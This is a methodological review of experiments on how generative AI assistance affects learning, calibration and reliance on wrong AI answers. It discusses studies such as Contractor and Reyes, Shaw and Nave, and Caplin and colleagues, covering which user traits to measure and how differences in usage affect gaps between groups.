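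In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students both right after a learning task and later. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. About half the students, chosen at random, could use AI, including a ChatGPT account that was already open, and about 68% of that group did. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, 204 of the students returned to take a ten-question test and write another essay, again without AI.

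Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. On a longer test a week later, they scored 5.1 points higher. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations, because the control group's scores varied less on the second test. The advantage therefore held steady in standard deviations but shrank by a quarter in percentage points, and the data are too imprecise to distinguish between a steady advantage and a shrinking one.

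Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to separate students who had the AI do the work from those who used it for explanations or feedback. Students who had it do the work scored 0.54 SD above the control group on their first essays. On the essays they wrote alone a week later, their advantage was 0.02 SD. If the study had ended after the first session, these students would have appeared to be better writers.

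Unaided tests also have to be unaided in practice. Proctors' observations and students' own reports showed a rule-breaking rate of 4.9% in the control group and a rate 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for up to about a third of the gain on the first test. It cannot directly explain the gain a week later, because the violations occurred on the first test.

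These students learned more with AI, while those in Liu and colleagues' experiments did worse after using it. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Learning fractions takes practice, which the assistant could do for the user. The Middlebury students had to learn unfamiliar facts, and they most often asked for explanations. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments that ended in an unaided test. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, and the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

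A delayed test is the best evidence of learning, but it can mislead about reasoning if it only asks people to recall facts. The results can also be skewed if people drop out or study the topic before the test. Neither was a serious problem here, as 97% returned and fewer than 1% said they had studied the topic.

### Whether the weaker students gained

Contractor and Reyes released an earlier analysis of the same experiment in March 2026 and wrote in its abstract that the gains were concentrated among "middle-performing students". They dropped this claim from the abstract of the July version but kept it in the main text.

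The claim rests on the share of students who reached each score. In the July figures, AI access raised the share with at least two of five correct answers by 8.0 percentage points and the share with at least three by 9.6. It hardly changed the share with four or five. Neither increase is significant at the 5% level. More importantly, these figures show which scores became more common, not which students improved. A student who got three questions right with AI could be a weak student who would otherwise have got one, or a strong student on a bad day.

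To find out who gained, researchers have to sort students by something measured beforehand, and the two versions report different results when they do this. In March, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with low college grades gained the most on the first test (0.40 SD) but had almost no advantage a week later. They concluded that AI narrows gaps at first and may widen them over time. In July, they reported that the quarter of students with the lowest grades gained only 0.05 SD on the first test, while the other three quarters gained 0.19 to 0.29 SD. The pattern was similar when they split students by SAT score, with a gain of 0.06 SD in the bottom quarter. They now suggest that AI may widen gaps.

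The March version doesn't make clear whether "low" grades meant the bottom quarter or the bottom half. Settling this would not remove the disagreement, because the July figures imply an average gain of at most about 0.17 SD for the bottom half. The SAT results also differ in method. In March, Contractor and Reyes estimated the missing scores of about a quarter of students, while in July they used only reported scores.

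Neither version is reliable evidence of who gains more. A quarter of the sample is about 53 students, or about 26 with AI and 26 without. The standard error of the effect in such a group is roughly √(1/26 + 1/26), or 0.28 SD, so an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.5 SD to a gain of 0.6. The March version states that the experiment was too small to detect differences between subgroups. The average effect on the first test is more reliable, and it changed little between versions, from 0.25 to 0.27 SD.

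Even a precise result would apply only to a narrow range of people. The bottom quarter at Middlebury had an average SAT score of 1185, which is higher than the scores of about three quarters of test takers.

### Confidence

An assistant that makes people more confident without making them more accurate can do harm that does not show up in test scores. The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right. Suppose novices are 60% sure and 50% right without AI, and 85% sure and 75% right with it. They are overconfident by 10 points either way. If they then lose the AI, fall back to 50% right and remain 80% sure, their overconfidence rises to 30 points. Studies therefore need to measure calibration both with and without the AI.

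At Middlebury, AI raised test scores but didn't change students' ratings of their own knowledge. Those ratings can't be checked for accuracy, so after the second test Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it if they had been allowed to use it. Students without AI guessed 25.2 percentage points on average, about five times the measured effect of 5.1. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.8.

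Students' guesses in the second group were typically about 15 points away from the measured effect, but the group looks well calibrated on average because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. Part of the 15-point gap may not be error, because the measured effect is an average and AI may have helped some students more than others. Researchers who compare groups should report the average size of the error as well as its direction.

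The two versions also differ on how students judged their own scores. In March, Contractor and Reyes reported that students overestimated their scores, believing they had answered more than six of ten questions correctly when the average was 4.9. In July, they reported that students underestimated their scores, guessing about 37% when the average was 51%. This experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether students were overconfident.

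People who know nothing can score well if calibration is the only measure. Someone who guesses on true-or-false questions and claims to be 50% sure of each answer is perfectly calibrated.

### When the AI is wrong

Suppose an assistant is right on 80% of questions. Less careful users copy every answer, so they score 80%. Careful users check each answer. They score 90% on the questions the assistant gets right, because they sometimes reject a good answer, and 40% on those it gets wrong. Their overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, which is also 80%. The two groups score the same on the whole test, but careful users score 40 percentage points higher on the questions the assistant gets wrong.

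Users who copy the assistant's answers and users who check them score differently once its accuracy changes. If it is right only 60% of the time on harder material, those who copy score 60% and those who check score 70%. If a better model is right 95% of the time, those who copy score 95% and those who check score 87.5%. Researchers can predict these results from separate scores for the questions the AI got right and wrong, but not from an overall score.

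Liu and colleagues gave the assistant in their fraction experiments the correct solutions, so the high scores of people who used it do not measure whether they would have caught a mistake.

Relying on the AI's own mistakes gives a poor comparison, because it tends to fail on hard questions that people would also get wrong alone. A better method is to plant wrong answers on randomly chosen questions, as the researchers Shaw and Nave did. Comparing participants' scores on those questions with the control group's then shows how much the bad advice lowered accuracy.

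Accuracy on these questions is misleading on its own, because a person who rejects everything the AI says will score well. Researchers should report both how often people accept the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) and how often they accept its correct ones.

### Matching the outcome to the question

Every outcome has its own gap change, so testing many outcomes raises the risk of a chance finding, just as testing many moderators does. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome, based on what they want to know, before they collect data.

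| Question | Outcome needed | Earliest moment to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the work people hand in? | Quality of work with AI, marked by graders who don't know who used it | When they hand it in |
| Do people catch the AI's mistakes? | Accuracy on questions where the AI is wrong, and acceptance of its correct answers | During the task |
| Do people know how likely they are to be right? | Confidence in each answer compared with accuracy, with and without AI | Right after each answer |
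| Do people understand the work they handed in? | Questions about the same problem, without AI | As soon as the AI is gone |
| Can people reason alone? | New problems of the same kind, without AI | As soon as the AI is gone |
| Do people give up sooner? | Share of new problems skipped, with pay for correct answers | As soon as the AI is gone |
| Have people learned something that lasts? | A fresh test without AI | After a delay, such as the week Contractor and Reyes used |

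## Choosing which differences between users to measure

An experiment that sorts users by the wrong characteristic can fail to show who gains and who loses from AI assistance, even if it measures the right outcomes. The main candidates are skill at the task, calibration, need for cognition, fluid intelligence, trust in AI and experience with AI.

### How to measure each one

The best measure of *prior skill* is a test of the same kind of problem, taken without AI. Self-ratings are a weaker substitute. When Anand and Idan asked students to rate their own knowledge, the ratings correlated 0.71 with test scores for machine learning and 0.60 for language models. The ratings therefore accounted for about half of the variation in scores on the first topic and about a third on the second. Anand and Idan also called students advanced if they got at least 8 of 15 questions right, although a student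 who got 7 right hardly differs from one who got 8.

The same test can also measure calibration if people state how sure they are of each answer, but it has to be long. For someone who gets 65% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of the score is 15 percentage points on a ten-question test and 5 points on an 80-question test. The ten-question test would usually miss overconfidence of 10 points.

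A questionnaire measures *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) included the statement "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and people who agree with it score lower. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used three statements, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used six. People answer such statements consistently, but that doesn't prove that those who say they enjoy thinking do more of it. *An Experimental Comparison* also included a 13-item scale of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. Open-mindedness of this kind is closer than need for cognition to what most people would call a good epistemic habit.

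*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured it with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) used 14 of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern.

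Researchers can ask about trust in AI in general or in the particular assistant people have just used, but only the general questions can come before the experiment. A single coarse question may not separate people well. In the experiment with six need-for-cognition statements, 92% of participants rated their trust in AI tools at 3 or more out of 5, which left few distrustful people for comparison. Trust may also predict some outcomes and not others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their work afterward (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

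Experience with AI is the easiest difference to ask about and probably the least informative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), answers ranged from having only heard of AI to being an AI researcher, but 68% of participants chose casual use or light use for work and study. People can also use a chatbot every day without learning to check its answers. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, found that effects did not differ significantly by prior experience (p = 0.855).

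### Why measurement has to come before random assignment

Suppose everyone starts with the same trust in an assistant, which then gives a wrong answer. People who notice the mistake trust it less afterwards. Researchers who measure trust only at the end will find that distrustful people were more likely to catch the mistake. They may conclude that distrust helps people catch mistakes, even though catching the mistake caused the distrust.

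Trust in an AI assistant can change quickly. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students trusted the assistant more after a single lecture component, and 17% trusted it less. The change may also differ by skill. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which less skilled workers' trust in AI agents rose more after use. If so, grouping people by their trust after use would partly group them by skill.

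Using AI can change the other characteristics too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment where AI improved people's performance but widened the gap between how well they did and how well they thought they did, so calibration measured afterwards is partly an effect of AI. A skill test at the end would also reflect anything people had learned or forgotten during the experiment. People who let the assistant do the work may be less tired when they take an intelligence test, or may answer differently when asked how much they enjoy thinking. Answers about experience with AI will include the experiment itself.

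Asking a question before the treatment carries the opposite risk, because it can change how people respond to the treatment. Someone who has just answered questions about trusting AI may check its answers more carefully than usual. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) show that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell even whether an interaction is positive or negative, whichever order they use. They propose asking a random half of participants before the treatment and the rest after it, which helps researchers judge how much the order matters.

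A simpler solution for most studies of AI is to measure the characteristics in a separate session some days earlier. Blackwell and colleagues cite a comparison of several political experiments that found similar results whether researchers measured moderators just before the treatment or in an earlier survey, so priming is often small. The risk from measuring late is probably larger here, because an assistant is supposed to change how people do the task.

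### Puzzles with tempting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, provide some of the most detailed evidence on which users follow an AI's mistakes. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

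In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI and 238 with an optional assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation in both cases. People with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

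People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. If the assistant is right on a share p of puzzles, access to it breaks even when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

which gives p = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%. Sampling error puts the true figure roughly between 26% and 46%. So an assistant that was wrong more often than right could still have raised the average score, because people did badly on these puzzles without help.

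This calculation assumes that people would rely on the assistant equally at any level of accuracy. Participants in Study 1 never learned whether their answers were right. Over a longer period, people might notice that an assistant is usually wrong and stop consulting it.

An assistant can make people more overconfident even when it doesn't make them less accurate. The assistant was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, about 5 points more than people without it. Their average confidence rose by more than their accuracy, and was 11.7 points higher (77.0% compared with 65.3%).

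### Each group has its own break-even point

For any group, let N be the score without AI, R the score when the AI is right, W the score when it is wrong, and p the share of cases in which it is right. The effect of access to AI is pR + (1 − p)W − N, so access neither helps nor hurts the group when p = (N − W) / (R − W). In this invented example, trusting and wary users score the same without AI.

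| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 45 | 85 | 15 | 43% |
| Wary users | 45 | 60 | 40 | 25% |

When the assistant is right 90% of the time, trusting users score 78 and wary users score 58. When it is right 50% of the time, both groups score 50. At 30%, trusting users score 36, below their score without AI, while wary users score 46, slightly above theirs. Two teams studying the same kinds of people could therefore report opposite changes in the gap between groups because their assistants made mistakes at different rates, so researchers should report all three scores for each group, along with how often the AI was right.

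Study 3 is a real example in which Shaw and Nave assigned people to groups at random. They recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them immediate feedback, plus a small payment and a lottery entry for each correct answer. Everyone had access to AI on all but one randomly placed puzzle.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |
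| Neither | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |

Payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they overrode it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. But their break-even point seems to be higher, because they also did much better without AI and so had more to lose from bad advice. Each break-even point has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, because the score without AI is based on one puzzle per person.

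### Trust mattered more consistently than thinking style

Shaw and Nave also measured participants' trust in AI, need for cognition and fluid intelligence. The table shows what each predicted.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | All studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trust in AI | More use, more following of wrong answers, lower accuracy when AI was wrong | More use, more following | Accuracy depended much more on whether AI was right |
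| Higher need for cognition | Less use, higher accuracy when AI was wrong, no clear effect on following | No clear effect on use or following | Accuracy depended slightly less on whether AI was right |
| Higher fluid intelligence | Less following of wrong answers, higher accuracy when AI was wrong, no clear effect on use | No clear effect on use or following | Accuracy depended less on whether AI was right |

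Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Of the trait results, only those for trust clearly repeated. The main text gives no separate trait results for Study 3. In Study 1, Shaw and Nave also measured the need for closure, a desire for definite answers. It predicted following the AI (p = 0.036) but not use of the AI or accuracy, and they dropped it from the later studies.

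In the pooled results, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. By Shaw and Nave's estimates, this ratio would be about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average in trust, 13 for someone that far above average in need for cognition, and 11 for someone that far above average in fluid intelligence.

The evidence in Study 2 linking AI use to a lower need for cognition is weaker than it looks. People who consulted the AI at least twice scored 3.36 on need for cognition, compared with 3.57 for those who rarely did, with a p-value below one in a billion. But the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which is impossible with 485 independent people, so it seems to count each person once per puzzle. A separate regression of use on need for cognition gave p = 0.10.

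### What these trait results leave open

Participants filled in the questionnaires and took the intelligence test after the puzzles. This order matters most for trust, because people who spotted a wrong answer had reason to lower their trust rating. In Study 3, half the participants also received feedback showing when they had gone wrong. Some of the strong association between trust and following wrong answers may therefore exist because participants' behaviour during the puzzles affected their trust ratings. Fluid intelligence is less likely to change during a short session.

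The trait results also compare accuracy when the AI was right with accuracy when it was wrong. This comparison shows whose answers depend most on the AI's. Measuring whom the AI helps or harms also requires each group's score without AI. Suppose people with high fluid intelligence solve 60% of puzzles alone and 45% when the AI is wrong, while others solve 35% and 20%. The more intelligent group scores 25 percentage points higher when the AI is wrong, but a wrong AI lowers both groups' accuracy by the same 15 percentage points.

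A smaller difference between trials where the assistant is right and trials where it is wrong is also ambiguous. It could mean that people lose less from bad answers or that they gain less from good ones. For example, someone who can solve all seven puzzles alone has nothing to gain from a correct assistant.

Shaw and Nave's main text reports no test of whether any trait matters differently with and without AI. They could run one on Study 1, where the 121 people without AI completed the same measures. The result would be informative for fluid intelligence but hard to interpret for trust, because using the assistant may have changed trust in only one group. The evidence so far supports the claim that trusting users follow wrong answers more often, but it does not establish that AI makes people with a low need for cognition reason worse than they would alone.

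### People who know how little they know

Caplin and colleagues compared people with and without AI, and tested skill and calibration together. They asked 732 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of people, half of whom were over 21, and state the probability that each person was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate on half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw one. The AI was an image model, not a chatbot. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and its stated probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

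They measured each person's skill and calibration on the 80 photographs that nobody saw with AI. Skill was accuracy, meaning the share of judgements on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and a smaller gap was better. About 80% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from a baseline of 65.5%. In a regression that included both skill and calibration, the gain was 2.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation (SD) of skill and 1.4 points larger for each additional SD of calibration. The following table uses these estimates to predict the gain for people one SD above or below average.

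| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | +9.7 points | +7.0 points |
| High skill | +5.4 points | +2.7 points |

All four kinds of people gain, so this isn't a crossing interaction. But a study that measured only skill would miss that people who know their ability is low gain most. They have a reason to defer to the AI's better estimates, whereas equally unskilled people who think they are good keep overriding them. In the group with AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its estimates.

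An online appendix by Caplin and colleagues separates photographs by whether the AI was right. Access to the AI raised accuracy by 13.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. By the same calculation as before, access improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time, compared with 36% for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The AI was right about 76% of the time. More confident people gained significantly less from its correct estimates, which fits the explanation that they ignored good advice. Wrong estimates seemed to hurt less confident people more, but chance could explain that difference.

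Caplin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They measured inequality by the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. AI reduced this gap by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. Perfect calibration without AI would hardly change it (5.80), but perfect calibration with AI would reduce it by 61%, to 2.30. The extra reduction comes from low-skilled people, who tended to be the worst calibrated.

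This last result is a projection, because nobody randomised calibration. It assumes that people trained to judge their own ability accurately would use AI as naturally well-calibrated people do. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour, so an experiment could test the assumption.

They also took some of their measurements too late. Participants in the AI group saw the AI's estimates in four of eight blocks of photographs, and three of the four blocks without AI came after they had started using it. If they learned something from the AI about judging ages or about their own limits, this changed their measured skill and calibration. Testing everyone on all 80 photographs before anyone used the AI would have avoided this.

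In Caplin and colleagues' main regression, people with lower intelligence test scores gained more from AI. This difference vanished when the researchers corrected for random error in the measures of skill and calibration, probably because the intelligence scores had reflected some of the skill that the photographs measured imperfectly. After the correction, the estimated benefit of AI varied more with skill and calibration.

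### Trust and need for cognition among programming students

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 students at the University of Florida 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would output. A chatbot recommended an answer for each piece, and six of its recommendations were deliberately misleading. Students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2% of the good ones.

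Pitts and colleagues define *appropriate reliance* as the share of problems on which a student accepts good advice or rejects bad advice. Students averaged 61.8%, only slightly more than the 57.1% (8 out of 14) they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (a correlation of −0.42). Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, so we again can't tell which caused which. They measured need for cognition beforehand, and its correlation with appropriate reliance was only 0.04. It mattered slightly for students with low trust. Among those one SD below average in trust, each additional SD of need for cognition went with about 1.5 percentage points more appropriate reliance, while among those one SD above average it went with about 0.5 points less. Self-rated knowledge of AI showed a similar pattern.

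These interactions are weak evidence. Pitts and colleagues tested four moderators, and the two significant p-values, 0.014 and 0.040, are both above the 0.0125 threshold that a simple correction for four tests would require. The experiment also cannot show whom access to the chatbot helps or harms, because every student had it.

### Skill at using AI

Anand and Idan found that skill with AI predicts who gains from using it. If this holds up, it would matter a great deal, because schools and employers could teach that skill. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%.

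The effect of access to ChatGPT did not vary significantly with college grades (p = 0.59) or the score on an earlier exam (p = 0.2). It did vary significantly with skill with AI (p < 0.05), which Anand and Idan call "AI interaction competence". Students who started with little knowledge gained more than others only if they had a lot of this competence. Among beginners with ChatGPT, an ordered list of topics to study seemed to help those with little competence most, but that result was not significant at the 5% level.

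Anand and Idan are inconsistent about how they measured this competence. They list it among the things students rated about themselves before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. They also say that students showed it "at baseline". If they inferred it from how students worked with ChatGPT during the three days, it cannot serve as a moderator, for the same reason as the chat-log codes of Yi and colleagues. Students who were learning well might also have looked more competent. Also, 20 students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with 9 who had it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the final exam. The idea deserves a better test, but this study is not strong evidence for it.

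### A short list of moderators

Most studies can manage with four moderators, measured in a session before random assignment.

| Moderator | How to measure it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | A long test of the same kind of task, without AI | It affects how much people can gain from right answers and lose from wrong ones, and research on teaching supports it best |
| Calibration | Confidence in each answer on that test | It predicted gains among equally skilled people, and training may improve it |
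| Trust in AI | Several questions about AI in general | It predicted following wrong answers in several experiments, but mostly when measured too late |
| Need for cognition | A six-item questionnaire | It is a direct measure of liking for effortful thought, and the evidence on it conflicts |

Prior skill and calibration should be the main moderators, and researchers should treat predictions about general ability and experience with AI as less certain. In older research on teaching, general ability was the most promising moderator after prior knowledge, but a long skill test may make measuring it redundant, as it did for Caplin and colleagues, so a fluid intelligence test is most useful when the skill test has to be short. Experience with AI is worth recording mainly to describe the sample.

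Skill at checking AI answers needs a separate test. Before random assignment, researchers could give everyone the same set of written answers, some containing planted errors, and count how many errors each person finds and how many correct answers they reject. This would measure the skill in everyone, including people later assigned to work without AI.

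## Separating access to AI from how much and how people use it

Researchers can measure people's skill, calibration and trust before they use an AI assistant, but cannot know in advance how much each person will use it. Differences in use can widen a gap between kinds of users even when the assistant helps everyone who uses it equally.

### Equal benefits, unequal use

Suppose a school offers every student a tutoring program that adds 10 points to the test score of anyone who uses it. If 60% of strong students and 20% of weak students use it, the offer raises the strong group's average by 6 points and the weak group's by 2, which widens the gap between them by 4 points.

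If the program does nothing for people who don't use it, then in each group

effect of access = share who use it × average effect on users

A group can gain more per user and still fall further behind if few of its members use AI. If each weak user gained 20 points instead of 10, the weak group's average would rise by 4 points and the gap would still widen by 2. The gap would stay the same only if each weak user gained 30 points.

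In the original example, a regression of scores on access would give an interaction of 4 points. That is the right estimate for a school deciding whether to offer the program. But it doesn't mean that the program teaches strong students better, and a school that thought so might rewrite the lessons when it should set aside time for weak students to use them.

The gap narrows instead if the tool harms its users. Suppose a chatbot that does students' homework lowers each user's exam score by 10 points. With the same rates of use, strong students would lose 6 points on average and weak students would lose 2, so the gap would shrink by 4 points.

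### Matthew effects in educational technology

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the extra credit that famous scientists get for their work, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The psychologist Keith Stanovich (1986) applied the term to children in *Matthew Effects in Reading*. Children who find reading easy read more, which builds their vocabulary and makes reading easier still, while children who struggle avoid books and fall further behind. In this account, much of the widening gap comes from differences in how much children read.

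Home computers may have had a similar effect. *Effects of a Summer Mathematics Intervention* cites a finding by Burkam and colleagues (2004) that differences in summer activities could explain about 25% of the summer gap in mathematics associated with family background. The most notable difference was whether a child used a computer for educational activities. This is a correlation, and families who encourage educational computer use probably help their children in other ways too.

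With online courses, how a school uses the technology matters as well as how much it uses. According to an article from WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, fully online courses hurt less proficient students, but students at nearly all levels do as well in "blended" courses, which include time with a teacher, as they do in ordinary ones.

### The 5 percent problem and its opposite

In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt pointed out that studies of online mathematics programs often report results only for students who used the program as recommended. Researchers at Khan Academy, a free practice website, studied 99 school districts and found an effect of 0.26 SD for the 4.7% of students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week. If the other students gained nothing, the average effect across all students was about 0.01 SD.

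Even the 0.26 SD may not be an effect of the program. A teacher quoted by Holt points out that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy, and such students might have gained as much from practice on paper. Holt also describes a Washington, DC, study of another program, Zearn, whose heaviest users were more likely to come from high-income areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern, so low use does not always widen gaps.

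Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, replied that generative AI has the opposite problem. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) argues that "dosage" is not an issue, because students have taken up AI everywhere without needing persuasion, and many use it to avoid schoolwork. The title of an earlier version, *The 50 Percent Problem*, refers to the share of students he believed had handed their homework over to AI completely.

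Riley overstates some of his evidence, which comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of Chinese secondary schools. His earlier version applies the 50% to all students, but the study reports it for students who had used AI for more than five months. About 80% of students had used AI at all, so the share of all students must be below 40%. His later version corrects this but still presents falls of 24% and 18% on two entrance exams as falls in overall performance. These are estimates for students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Across all students who had started, the estimated loss was about 7% on each exam.

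Riley is right about general chatbots, but AI tutors in schools still have Holt's problem. LA School Report describes a tutoring program whose students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Students seem to use AI readily when it finishes their work and much less when it makes them do the work themselves. If so, studies need to record how students use AI as well as how much, because an hour of each kind of use could have opposite effects on learning.

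### Three trials of AI tutors

In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers decided when students used an AI tutor. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the classes spent about half their lessons with Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. Students used Guided Learning for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and mathematics scores rose by 0.258 SD.

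Students who started ahead gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of initial skill, which implies a gain of about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below average and 0.45 SD for a student one SD above. Teachers scheduled the sessions, so the gap probably widened more because students benefited unequally from them than because some spent more hours in them. But each pair shared a device, so the stronger partner may have done most of the work. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held some students back. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students with both an initial and a final score, so about a fifth of the original students are missing from analyses that need both.

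Students in Tennessee had regular practice sessions too, but could ignore the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly assigned whole grades within 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with its tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers, in remedial mathematics classes. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software. Over two years, the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year.

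Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the AI contributed much to this gain, which was about what they would expect from Khan Academy without the AI. Although 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical student sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. Students rarely asked about their mistakes, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students but that most students didn't use it that way.

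The Tennessee trial found no clear differences between kinds of student. The interactions Oreopoulos and Low specified in advance, including the one with initial achievement, were small, but the data could rule out only large ones. Because all the students were in remedial classes, the trial also could not show whether strong students would have gained more, as they did in Sierra Leone.

The third trial found that access to an AI tutor harmed students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students who were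 the first in their family to attend university seemed to lose more.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities. If so, a tool can harm people through what they stop doing, even if every minute with it is useful. The fall in participation does not prove this, because students may have moved some of their studying from the course website to the tutor. Final grades also measure unaided reasoning less directly than a supervised exam does, since they can include work students did at home.

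A trial that did rely mostly on supervised exams had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI for their courses, and learning improved by 0.32 SD (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59). Instructors who build AI into their own teaching may be better at keeping it from replacing work that helps students learn, but the two trials differ in too many ways to show that this explains their different results.

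### Why heavy users are not a fair comparison with light users

Comparing heavy users of an assistant with everyone else can give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the two groups may already differ. Suppose an assistant has no effect on exam scores. Half the students are motivated and average 80, and the other half are unmotivated and average 60. If 80% of the unmotivated students and 20% of the motivated ones use the assistant heavily, the heavy users average 64 and the others 76, so the assistant appears to lower heavy users' scores by 12 points. The same comparison would make a useless practice program look effective if heavy use were more common among motivated students.

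Two recent studies tried to make the groups comparable. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 American graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using a few logical statements. Participants first worked alone for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, they were randomly assigned to have no AI, an AI that revealed the position of one object, or an AI that revealed the positions of three. They then worked alone again. The AI was simulated and always right. Using it was optional, and each request took a fifth of a point off the score for a solved puzzle.

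Wu and colleagues matched each user of the AI with a non-user who had been about equally fast and accurate in the first phase. The 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, did clearly worse than their matches at the end. They placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. The 36 light users did about as well as their matches.

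Matching adjusts for differences in starting skill, as far as an eight-minute test can measure it, but not for what happened later. Someone who got tired or stuck in the second phase would probably ask for more help and also do worse in the third. The non-users were also a mixed group. Of the 90 people who could use the AI, 30 never did, and the matching pool combined them with the 42 who had no AI. If those 30 were unusually determined to learn, comparing heavy users with them exaggerates the harm.

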